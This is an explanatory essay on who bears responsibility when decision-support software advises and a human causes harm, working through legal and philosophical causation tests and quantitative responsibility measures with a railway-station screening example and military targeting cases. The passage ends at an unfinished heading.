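# Who is responsible when a machine advises and a human does the harm

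## The chain from machine output to human act, and what “responsible” can mean

Decision support is software that informs, ranks or recommends while a human makes the decision that takes effect. Doctors use it to choose treatments, police to pick out suspects, and armed forces to find targets. Judges in several American states consult programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), a 2016 investigation found that judges did this without fully understanding how the program arrived at its figures, partly because the method was proprietary. When such a program is wrong and the human follows it, someone can lose their liberty or their life. Those who may have to answer for the harm range from the person who collected the data to the officer or commander who acted on the result.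 Deciding which of them is responsible, and in what sense, requires some statistics and philosophy of law.

### Software that advises and systems that act

Decision support is much older than the current interest in AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the 1970s, when such systems relied heavily on decision trees that people wrote by hand. Developers now mostly train programs to extract patterns from large amounts of data. In military use, Wood and colleagues separate intelligence processing, which turns sensor feeds and intercepted messages into information an analyst can use, from target nomination, which proposes a particular person or building for attack. They point out that the same mistake can occur in either, but has more serious consequences when the output is a name on a target list.

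Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it can select and engage targets without further human input, whereas a machine's recommendation leads to no strike unless someone acts on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks in both cases, but insists that the humans who use them must be the ones to comply with the law.

Most of the diplomatic debate so far has been about autonomous weapons. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, recommends that policy on military decision support borrow from that debate on oversight, legal compliance and accountability, but warns that decision support also raises issues that are missing from the debate or barely explored in it. The human decision itself is plausibly one of them. People worry that autonomous weapons leave nobody at the end of the chain to hold responsible.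 Because decision support always has a human there, it is easy to assume too soon that the question of responsibility is settled.

The human who approves a machine's recommendation may contribute very little to the decision. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, an Israeli database that combines phone records, social media connections and changes of residence into a risk score for each person, and flags the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve any lethal strike. Lavender is therefore decision support by definition, however brief the approval. Wood and colleagues worry that the way a system presents its recommendations can incline people to accept them, even when the decision is formally theirs alone.

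### From data to act

The chain is the sequence of people and systems from data collection to the harmful act. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates one with a fictional story about a man named Christo, whose phone enters an area that a foreign army is watching. The story was written as criticism and is not evidence of how often such things happen. However, Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, states that militaries already use the technology it describes.

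A model, which is a program fitted to earlier cases, uses call records, social media connections and street camera images to score each resident from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army. The system classifies everyone who scores seven or higher as a member, and Christo scores exactly seven. An analyst then sees the supporting evidence, which includes machine-translated social media posts, the share of Christo's online contacts who belong to the opposing army, and three trips past a military base. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating. That limit encourages automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its reliability and the other evidence warrant. The analyst skips part of the evidence and confirms the rating, a commander approves it, and a drone takes off.

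Every one of these steps depends on a human choice. Someone decided which records to collect and what the model should learn from. Someone set the threshold at seven; at eight, Christo's score would not have marked him as a combatant. Someone else designed the display, and someone allowed three minutes for reading it. A supplier is anyone upstream who provides the data, the tool or its output, and the decider is the human whose act follows the output.

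### A screening example

A smaller invented case makes the errors easier to count. Police screen 1,000 people at a railway station, and 100 of them are wanted. A data broker collected records, and a software company used them to build a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, usually by scoring each one and flagging those above a threshold. The police force bought the classifier, and an official at headquarters set the threshold. An officer at the barrier detains whoever the classifier flags. It flags 90 of the 100 wanted people and 45 of the other 900.

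| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not wanted | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of wanted people the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent people it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of wanted people in the crowd, here 10%. A salesman could truthfully tell the police that the classifier sorts 945 people in 1,000 correctly.

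The officer deals only with the 135 people who are flagged, so she never sees that figure in practice. Of those 135 people, 45 are innocent, or one in three.

It is easy to hear “5% false alarms” and conclude that 95% of flags are right. But the false alarm rate starts from innocent people and counts how many get a flag, while the officer needs to start from the flags and count the innocent people among them. To get from one to the other she needs the base rate. With *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false alarm rate and *b* for the base rate:

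share of flagged people who are innocent = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *hb*]

Here that gives 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.09), which is one third. Suppose the police move the same classifier to a busier station, where 10,000 people pass and again 100 are wanted. If its hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same, it still flags 90 wanted people, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 others. About 85% of the people the officer stops are now innocent, although nobody has changed the software. A company that knows its error rates but not where the police will use the tool cannot work out how many flags will be wrong, and neither can an officer who knows her station but has never seen the error rates.

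The threshold matters as much. Suppose the official at headquarters raises it, and the classifier at the original station now flags 70 wanted people and 9 innocent ones. Only about one flag in nine is now a mistake, but 30 wanted people go unflagged instead of 10. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, any threshold trades one error against the other. In setting it, the official is choosing how many innocent people will be stopped by an officer he may never meet.

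### Hart's four senses of “responsible”

When one of the 45, an innocent traveller, spends the night in a cell, people can give different answers about who is responsible without disagreeing, because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.

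As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. Hart calls this role-responsibility: the duties that come with a position or a task. He counts even informal arrangements as roles, such as when two friends on a mountain trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. At the station, the official has a duty to choose a defensible threshold, and the officer has a duty to detain people only on adequate grounds. An organisation can also assign roles badly. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) propose that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The role of Christo's analyst is not achievable, because it allows only three minutes to check posts translated from a dialect the analyst does not speak.

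The captain got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship in the sense that he caused it. Things as well as people can have this causal responsibility, and the captain himself held the winter storms responsible. In the same sense, a classifier or a single mislabelled photograph can be responsible for the traveller's night in a cell. This use of the word does not imply blame, though people often think it does. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England's guidance to investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word “cause” altogether, because it is “strongly associated with blame and liability”. They advise keeping the word and remembering its limits. In their view, causing a harm is necessary but never sufficient for legal liability or for moral responsibility.

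There were rumours that the captain was insane, but his doctors considered him responsible for his actions. Hart calls this capacity-responsibility, which is the ability to understand what law or morality requires, reason about it and control one's conduct accordingly. The courts found him criminally responsible for his negligence and legally responsible for the loss of life and property, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths. These are forms of liability-responsibility, which concerns who must face punishment, pay compensation or take the blame.

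Most senses of "responsible" don't apply to the classifier. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems can have tasks and cause things, but cannot bear duties or liability, because no legal system treats them as persons and they cannot choose to act differently. Companies and police forces can bear duties and liability, because the law recognises them as persons and their members can choose.

### Answering for a harm and deserving blame for it

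Moral liability in Hart's sense comes close to blameworthiness, but Hart did not treat them as the same. Gardner (2008) explains in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* that Hart thought a morally responsible person meets some of the conditions for blame, mainly psychological ones. The officer who detains the traveller may well meet those if she acts with a clear head and of her own accord. Whether she deserves blame also depends on whether detaining him was wrong.

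Gardner thinks Hart still made too much of blame. For Gardner, responsibility is basically the ability to explain oneself, by offering a justification or an excuse for what one did, and this would matter even in a world without courts or punishment. People often want to know who was responsible so that they can ask that person why.

*Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) develops this into a distinction between two stages, answerability and liability to blame. Suppose you come home to find your parked car badly damaged, and a neighbour tells you that he drove into it. You should not blame him yet, but he is answerable to you, which means he owes you an explanation and you can criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. He may have swerved to avoid a child, which would justify the damage, or his steering may have failed although he maintained the car conscientiously, which would excuse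 it. If he had not checked the steering for years, its failure would not excuse him. He becomes liable to blame only if his explanation falls short.

Duff argues that in ordinary moral life, people must answer even for harms they cause by blameless accident. In criminal court, a defendant has nothing to answer for most offences until the prosecution proves both the act and a guilty state of mind. So the officer may owe an explanation to all 45 innocent people she detains without deserving blame for any of the detentions. "The system flagged you" is the start of an explanation, and a better one if she had good reason to trust the flag. It also raises questions for the official who set the threshold.

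Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an act only if two conditions are met, which *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Rudy-Hiller, 2022) describes separately. The control condition requires that the person had adequate control over the act. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, what the act involved. Duff gives the example of a valuable vase that you help to break. You are not to blame if a running child knocked you into it, because you lacked control, or if someone had just put it behind the door you opened, because you did not know it was there.

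Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds a version of the pairing of control and knowledge at the core of Hart's work and traces it back at least to Aristotle. The distinction between the two is not entirely settled, since some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes. For decision support it helps to keep them separate, because a person can have one without the other. An officer may be free to ignore a flag but not know how often flags are wrong, while an engineer may know the error rates precisely but have no say over where the police use the tool.

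At the station, the officer seems the obvious person to blame. She chose to detain the traveller when she could have asked him a few questions first, and the flag had not affected him until she acted. But Porter and colleagues warn that the last human in a long chain is often not the most culpable, and is often just the easiest to sue. A colleague who took her shift and followed the same flags would have detained the same 45 innocent people, while the higher threshold would have spared 36 of them. Still, the officer, not the threshold, detained the traveller. If she acted last, and acted freely, why look further up the chain?

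## When a machine's output counts as a cause of the harm

The officer acts last but is not necessarily the only cause of the detention. A factual cause is anything that helped bring about the harm, and a single night in a cell can have many. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for identifying these causes. The tests give the same results when the detention could have come about in only one way, but their results start to differ when there is a second way.

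### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an act caused an injury if and only if the injury would not have happened without the act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where one person sues another for a wrong such as negligence.

Suppose police rules allow the officer to detain only people the classifier has flagged, and she must approve each detention. The classifier flags an innocent traveller and she approves his detention. If either the flag or her approval had been missing, he would not have been detained, so both are but-for causes of his detention. The official's choice of the lower threshold is also a but-for cause if the traveller is among the 36 innocent people whom the classifier would not have flagged at the higher threshold. It is not a but-for cause if he is one of the nine whom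 the classifier would have flagged at either threshold.

Suppose the rules also let her act on tips, and an informant has named the same man. The tip and the flag reach her together, and she would have locked him up on either one alone. Removing just one of them would not have kept him out of a cell, so by the but-for test neither is a cause. This is overdetermination, and the test's result is hard to accept because the software company and the informant could each avoid responsibility by pointing to the other.

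The but-for test also has trouble when the flag arrives first. The officer detains the traveller at nine because of the flag, but an unread tip would have led her to detain him at five past. The flag plainly caused the detention, yet without it he would still have spent the night in a cell. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Defining the harm as being detained at nine makes it depend on the flag, but anything that delayed the arrest by a minute would then also count as a cause. Nor does that definition help when the flag and tip arrive together. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, argue that the but-for criterion is inadequate, although it dominates in philosophy, law and economics.

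### The NESS test

Hart and Tony Honoré described an alternative, which Wright developed in much more detail in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under this test, called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set), a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and were together enough for the harm, but would not have been enough without that factor.

When the flag and the tip arrive together, one set of conditions sufficient for a detention consists of the flag, the rule that lets the officer act on it, and her readiness to do so. The other two conditions would not be sufficient without the flag, so the flag is a cause. The tip doesn't change this because it isn't in the set. Replacing the flag with the tip gives another sufficient set, so the tip is also a cause.

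In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) reported that most scholars considered Wright's version an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Wright, the test's leading advocate, says in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) that academics generally accept it and that courts increasingly do once they hear of it.

The weak point of the test is the word "sufficient". Halpern describes a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for Pamela's death, which would make Claire a cause of it. Wright answers that the set of conditions must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern objects that the test gives no rule for when to add such a condition, so it is unclear whether the set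 should also state that Pamela had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote.

The unread tip raises the same problem. A tip and an officer who acts on tips seem to be enough for a detention, so the test would count the tip as a cause even though the officer never read it. To exclude the tip, we have to add the condition that she acted on it, which is close to what the test was supposed to establish.

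### Actual causation in structural models

A structural causal model makes these assumptions explicit. It consists of variables and of equations that state how each variable depends on the others. Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, used such models to define actual causation, meaning the causation of one particular event. For the station, let *F* stand for the flag, *A* for the officer's approval, *T* for the tip and *D* for the detention, each with the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. If a detention requires both flag and approval, and she approves whatever the classifier flags, the equations are:

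*A* = *F*

*D* = min(*F*, *A*)

The minimum of two such numbers is 1 only when both are 1. To test a factor, you set it to a different value, ignoring its own equation, and recalculate everything that depends on it. *D* becomes 0 if you set *F* to 0, or if you set *A* to 0 while *F* stays at 1. The flag and the approval are therefore both causes, as they were under the other tests.

When flag and tip arrive together and either is enough for her, the equations become:

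*A* = max(*F*, *T*)

*D* = *A*

Setting *F* to 0 doesn't change the maximum as long as *T* is 1. Halpern and Pearl's solution is to let us change other variables too. If we suppose there was no tip, the detention depends on the flag, so the flag counts as a cause.

Without some limit, this freedom would make causes of things that did nothing. In the version that Halpern reviews in 2014, the harm must still occur under the supposed change whenever the factor is present, even if we put the events between factor and harm back to what they really were. The unread tip shows why this matters. Let *U* stand for the officer's acting on the tip, which she does only if no flag has reached her first, and leave her approval in the background:

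*U* = min(*T*, 1 − *F*)

*D* = max(*F*, *U*)

Both the flag and the tip exist, but she never acts on the tip, so *U* is 0. To show that the tip is a cause, we would have to suppose there was no flag. The tip would then have to produce a detention even with *U* set back to its real value of 0, which it cannot do. The flag passes the test because, if we suppose there was no tip, the detention depends on the flag.

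A model without *U* treats the flag and the tip alike, and both count as causes. Halpern concludes that anyone who argues that one thing rather than another caused a harm needs evidence of something that would have differed between the two cases, such as the side on which a bullet entered the body. At the station, a log of which message the officer opened would provide that evidence.

### A flag used as cover, and a machine that stayed silent

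Suppose the officer disliked the traveller on sight and had decided to detain him before she looked at the screen. When he complains, she cites the flag as her reason. If *C* stands for her earlier decision, the equation is *D* = *C*, and the flag is not a cause because it is not in the equation. But a modeller who believed that she would have acted on either might write *D* = max(*C*, *F*), and then the flag would be a cause under both the NESS test and Halpern and Pearl's definition. Which equation is right depends on whether she relied on the flag. The software's error rates cannot establish that, and she has a motive to say that she did.

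A flag that only provides cover can also be a cause. If her sergeant refuses to approve any detention without a flag, then *D* = min(*C*, *F*), and the flag is a but-for cause even though it did not change her mind.

The last variant concerns one of the ten wanted people the classifier misses. Nothing appears on the screen, so the officer does not look at the man's face, and he goes on to attack a passenger. Let *L* stand for her looking and *H* for the attack, and assume that she would have recognised and stopped him if she had looked:

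*L* = *F*

*H* = 1 − *L*

If the classifier had flagged him, the attack would not have happened. Its failure to flag him is a but-for cause, and also a NESS cause if the sufficient set can include things that did not happen. Wright, in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, explains that an omission usually contributes to a result through the failure of a process that would have prevented that result. In this case, the process that failed was the officer's check.

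Omissions are hard to treat as causes because there are so many of them. Any other officer in the building could have looked at the man and did not. Halpern describes a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom forgets to treat his assigned patient. The other 99 did not treat the patient either, but few people would call them causes of his illness. Halpern therefore ranks situations by how normal they are, and considers only changes that lead to a situation at least as normal as the real one. What is normal depends on frequency, moral rules and conventions. A classifier that flags 90% of wanted people would normally have flagged this man, so its failure to flag him still counts as a cause. The inaction of officers on other platforms does not count, because they do not normally watch this barrier.

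Halpern admits that the ranking gives the modeller a lot of freedom, since a suitable ranking can stop almost any event from counting as a cause. The choice of variables gives the modeller similar freedom. If the software company leaves the threshold out of its model, the threshold cannot be a cause in that model. Halpern thinks this freedom is an advantage, because people then have to argue about which model describes the world better. That seems right for a philosophy seminar, but at an inquiry the party that built the system may be the only one able to write the equations.

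### Where the NESS test and the structural test disagree

*AUDITA* (2026), a paper on harmful outcomes in systems of several AI agents, proves that the NESS test and a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation identify the same causes in models where adding a factor can only push towards the harm. The two can give different results when one event prevents another.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) gives the example of someone who loads a gun that nobody fires. In a version set at a station, the classifier flags a traveller and the officer rejects the flag. A colleague then detains the traveller on a hunch, which he would not have done if the officer had accepted the flag. Halpern's later definition, from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), allows a combination of events to be a cause. The flag and its rejection are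 together a cause under this definition, because the traveller would have gone free if there had been no flag and the officer had been ready to accept one. Under the NESS test the flag is not part of a cause, because it could have contributed to the detention only if the officer had accepted it. Beckers sides with the NESS test here, and it is hard to see why a company should answer for a detention when the officer rejected its product's flag.

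But the NESS test has its own problem. Suppose the classifier doesn't flag a traveller, so the officer relies on the tip and detains him. She would not have used the tip if the classifier had flagged him, so the missing flag helped to cause her use of the tip, which caused the detention. Linking these steps makes the missing flag a cause of the detention, even though she would also have detained him if he had been flagged.

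Beckers therefore adds a condition and calls the result Counterfactual NESS. A factor counts as a cause only if some alternative to it would not have caused the harm along the same path or part of it. Here the alternative to silence is a flag, which would have caused the detention along part of the same path, without going through the tip, so the silence does not count as a cause. Wright objects in principle to building causation on structural equations, but *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) presents them as a good way to state Wright's own test precisely.

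None of these definitions is generally accepted. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Beckers calls Halpern and Pearl's definition by far the most influential, but says dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's original account.

### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

All of these tests give yes or no answers. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number. If a factor is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is, the degree is

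1 / (1 + *k*)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends on this factor. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six has degree 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the winner gets all 11, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each has degree 1/6.

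When the flag and the approval are both necessary, *k* is 0 and each scores 1. When the flag and the tip arrive together, the detention depends on the flag only if we remove the tip, so *k* is 1 and the flag and the tip each score 1/2.

| Situation | Machine's output | Officer's act or omission | Informant's tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention requires flag and approval | 1 | 1 | – |
| Flag and tip arrive together | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
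| Flag arrives first, tip lies unread | 1 or 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Officer had already decided | 0 | 1 | – |
| Classifier silent, officer does not look | 1 | 1 | – |

The flag that arrives first scores 1 if we may suppose that the officer would have ignored the tip in front of her had there been no flag on her screen, because the detention then depends on the flag with no other change. If that is too far-fetched, we have to remove the tip as well to make the detention depend on the flag, and the flag scores 1/2.

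The degrees in a row need not add up to 1; with flag and tip together, they add up to 2. They measure how close the harm came to depending on each factor, not how much of the harm each factor produced, so a court would need a further rule to use them to divide compensation.

Scores also fall as the number of sources grows. If five databases had each been enough to get the traveller detained, each would score 1/5, although the harm to him would be the same. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use the same number to measure how well a system tolerates faults, and an engineer wants no single component to score high. For suppliers of bad information, such redundancy would be an easy way to look less responsible. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly a naive" one and considers alternatives, such as giving some variables more weight than others.

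Calculating the degree of responsibility requires knowing all the facts. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for uncertainty by averaging the degree of responsibility over the situations a person thought possible before acting. Suppose an engineer at the software company thinks it equally likely that an officer will ignore a wrong flag, that she will need it to detain someone, or that a tip will arrive with it. The degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1 and 1/2, so the degree of blame is their average, 1/2.

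### Beckers's definition of moral responsibility

Beckers combines causation and belief into a definition of moral responsibility for an outcome. The agent must have control over the act, which Beckers simply assumes. Two further conditions do the work:

- **Causal condition:** the act caused the outcome, in the Counterfactual NESS sense.
- **Epistemic condition:** by the agent's own estimate, some other act would have made the outcome less likely. An act that left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause also counts.

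An officer who knows that one flag in three is wrong believes that detaining a flagged traveller carries a one in three chance of locking up an innocent man, while letting him pass carries none. If she detains him and he turns out to be innocent, she meets both conditions for responsibility. She is not necessarily to blame, because Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which also depends on how bad the outcome was, what the alternatives were and what drawbacks they had. Responsibility in this sense is close to what Duff calls answerability.

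The second half of the epistemic condition covers cases where each person could excuse herself by pointing to the other. Suppose two officers sign the detention order together, each certain that the other would have detained the traveller alone. Neither believes that refusing would have helped him, so neither would be responsible under a definition based only on the probability of the harm. Beckers finds that unacceptable. Under his definition, both are responsible because each could have made herself less likely to be a cause of the detention without making the detention more likely.

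The probability of the harm still takes priority over the probability of causing it, because people can sometimes avoid causing a harm only by making it more likely. Beckers imagines a man who thinks there is a 60% chance that someone else will set off a bomb. If he flips his own switch, the explosion becomes certain, but the detonators are wired so that the probability that his choice causes it falls from 60% to 40%. Nobody would accept that lower probability as an excuse for making the explosion certain.

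A more serious difficulty is that the definition uses the agent's own probabilities. Suppose another officer misunderstood the salesman and is certain that the classifier never flags an innocent person. She sees no chance of locking up an innocent man whatever she does, so she fails the epistemic condition and is not responsible. She escapes responsibility because she carelessly never asked about the error rates, while the careful officer who learned them is responsible. Beckers introduces the condition by saying that the agent should have been able to foresee the harm, but the formal definition does not cover what she should have foreseen.

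Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame can take account of what a person should have known. In their example, a doctor gives a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if it is based on what the doctor believed, but high if it is based on what the doctor should have known from the medical literature. They note that a lawyer would try to persuade the court to use the second standard. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) criticizes several earlier formal frameworks for ignoring what people in a given position can be expected to know. Using a reasonable officer's probabilities instead of the actual officer's could repair Beckers's definition, but somebody would then have to decide what a reasonable officer knows, because that can't be derived from the equations.

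### Can a cause that is a machine also be blamed?

The three tests identify causal responsibility in Hart's sense, which things can have as well as people. In one of Halpern's examples, an arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have started the fire. The arsonist and the lightning each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but only the arsonist can be prosecuted. The name "degree of responsibility" is therefore misleading. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which seem necessary for moral judgement. Wright likewise separates causation from who is legally responsible and who finally has to pay.

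Beckers questions the usual assumption that an AI system is not even a candidate for blame. He suggests that an AI system meets the control condition for any outcome that results from the correct operation of its program. The system could then be morally responsible for that outcome, which on Beckers's account is necessary but not sufficient for blame. But a working thermostat controls the heating in this sense too, so the condition excludes very little. The station's classifier would also have difficulty meeting the epistemic condition, because it estimates whether a traveller is wanted, not what will happen to him if it flags him. A system that predicts the results of its own actions and chooses between them would come closer to meeting it.

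In a doctoral thesis, Porter takes a position between these views. Porter holds that existing autonomous systems are not the kind of agent that can be morally responsible, but sees nothing incoherent or physically impossible in a system that could be. For now, Porter traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate to the system, even if they no longer had control or knowledge when the harm occurred. They are also blameworthy if their purpose did not justify the risk they imposed on others. At the station, this would mean asking the police force why it put the classifier at the barrier.

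## How much the human adds: measures of causal share

The police force could reply that the classifier only advises and that an officer makes every decision. The strength of that reply depends on what the officer does with the advice. If she approves every flag without reviewing it, her approval still counts as a cause of each detention, and its degree of responsibility is 1, the highest on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Yet anyone who had the list of flags could predict whom she would detain. A measure of causal share quantifies how much she adds to the flags.

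Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer such a measure. The two industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University wanted something a designer could use before anything goes wrong. Their ResQu score averages over all the cases a human and a machine are likely to handle together, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degree starts from one known set of events.

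### Entropy and the ResQu formula

The score relies on entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before you learn it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A fair coin has two outcomes, each with probability 1/2, and log₂ of 1/2 is −1, so a toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads will usually be right.

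Conditional entropy, written *H*(*X* | *Y*), is the uncertainty about *X* that remains on average once you know *Y*. Douer and Meyer describe the machine by its measurements *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ, its analysis *Y*ₐ and the action it selects, *Y*ₛ. With *Z* for the action that finally takes place, the human's share is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

The human's share is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the machine's measurements, conclusions and proposals are known, divided by the total uncertainty about the action. Douer and Meyer assume that no noise enters along the way, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The share is 0 if the machine's variables completely determine the action, and 1 if the action is independent of them.

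When a classifier advises and the human has the last word, two variables are enough, the flag *Y* and the human's decision *X*:

Resp = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*, *Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*)

Here *H*(*X*, *Y*) is the entropy of the flag and the decision taken together.

### The officer's share at the station

The classifier at the original station flags 135 of 1,000 travellers. An officer who detains exactly those 135 scores 0, because no uncertainty about her decision remains once you know the flag. Suppose another officer detains 70% of the flagged people and 2% of the rest. Her score takes five steps:

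1. She detains 0.135 × 0.70 + 0.865 × 0.02 = 0.1118 of all travellers, or about 112 in 1,000.
2. The entropy of her decision is −0.1118 log₂ 0.1118 − 0.8882 log₂ 0.8882 = 0.505 bits.
3. Among flagged people her decisions split 70 to 30, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. Among the others they split 2 to 98, which has an entropy of 0.141 bits.
4. Weighting these by the size of each group gives 0.135 × 0.881 + 0.865 × 0.141 = 0.241 bits.
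5. Her share is 0.241 / 0.505, or about 0.48.

Half of the 0.241 bits comes from the people without a flag, although she detains only 17 of them. If police rules let her detain only flagged people, and she still released 30% of those, her share would fall by nearly half, to about 0.26.

### Two laboratory experiments

Douer and Meyer also calculate the share that a perfectly rational user would have. This share depends mainly on how well the human and the machine can each tell the two classes apart. Douer and Meyer measure this ability as sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for the two classes. A more sensitive machine lowers the human's share, and a more sensitive human raises it. The human's share is below 20% if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human and both weigh the possible errors the same way.

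The station classifier's error rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 2.9. Suppose the officer's own sensitivity is 1 and she agrees with the official about how bad each error is. On Douer and Meyer's assumptions, a rational officer's share would then be only about 0.03. She should overrule the classifier only when what she sees is very striking.

People do not always behave like that. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors in a simulated factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and the 40% that were defective tended to be longer. A red or green square showed how a classification system had judged the item. The student then accepted or rejected it, gaining one point for a correct decision and losing one for rejecting an intact item or two for accepting a defective one.

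Half of the students saw two sets of lengths that overlapped a lot, which gave them a sensitivity of 1. The other half had an easier task and a sensitivity of 2.3. Everyone completed 100 trials with an accurate system (right about 87% of the time) and 100 with a less accurate one (right about 69% of the time). Douer and Meyer compared the rational user's share with the share they measured from the students' decisions, and with the students' ratings of their own contribution.

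| Student's ability | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The biggest gap between the measured and calculated shares is in the second row. Low-ability students with an accurate system should have relied on it almost entirely, ignoring the rectangles and going by the colour of the square, but their measured share was almost four times the calculated one. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability.

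The ratings in the last column are out of 7, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages in the other columns. After rescaling, the average ratings were close to the measured shares, so the students had a fairly accurate sense of how much they contributed. They did not have an accurate sense of how much they should have contributed. Their ratings also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had actually added.

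In the second experiment, 30 low-ability students used two systems that were equally sensitive but had different thresholds. One threshold suited the students' points scheme. The other produced a red square for almost every defective item, but also for 65% of intact ones. The calculated share was 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, and the measured shares were 43% and 85%. The measured shares were again higher than the calculated ones, as in the first experiment, this time with new students. The result also suggests that the official at headquarters can change how much an officer contributes just by moving the threshold.

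Across the six group averages, calculated and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. Correlation measures only how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it can be this high even when one prediction is off by 34 percentage points. The participants were mostly engineering students, who learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas police officers seldom get such feedback.

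### Overruling at random and overruling well

The officer with a share of 0.48 might be excellent at recognising faces or might be guessing. Suppose two officers each detain 70% of the flagged travellers and 2% of the others. One picks at random which flagged people to release and which unflagged people to detain. The other releases only innocent people and finds all ten wanted people whom the classifier missed.

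| Officer | Wanted people detained | Innocent people detained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every flag | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| Overrules at random | 63 | 49 | 0.48 |
| Overrules with good judgement | 100 | 12 | 0.48 |
| Tosses a coin for everyone | 50 | 450 | 1 |
| Does the opposite of every flag | 10 | 855 | 0 |

The random officer does worse than the obedient one on both counts but has the same share as the good judge, because the formula includes the flags and the detentions but not who was wanted. Assuming that no noise enters the system doesn't help, since an officer's whim is as much her own contribution as her insight. Douer and Meyer's calculated share avoids the problem because it assumes a rational user, who would never guess. The measured share still has the problem, and low-ability students with the accurate system had a substantial share because they overruled it badly.

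The score is also hard to call causal because, in the two-variable case, it equals 1 minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, an older statistic for how well one variable predicts another. An officer might make up her mind before she looks at the screen, and her decisions might always happen to match the flags. Her share would be 0, although she would detain the same people with the screen switched off. To find out whether the flags influence her, the police would have to switch the screen off for a while and see whether her decisions change.

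*Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) instead separates influence from responsibility for what has already happened. An agent's influence is the range of probabilities of a bad outcome that the agent could bring about by choosing differently. Responsibility comes from the avoidable risk that the agent took. An officer who follows every flag but is free to release anyone has full influence over whether an innocent traveller is detained, and she is responsible for the risk of detaining him. This is closer to how people ordinarily judge such cases, but it requires working out what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

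### Does a low share excuse?

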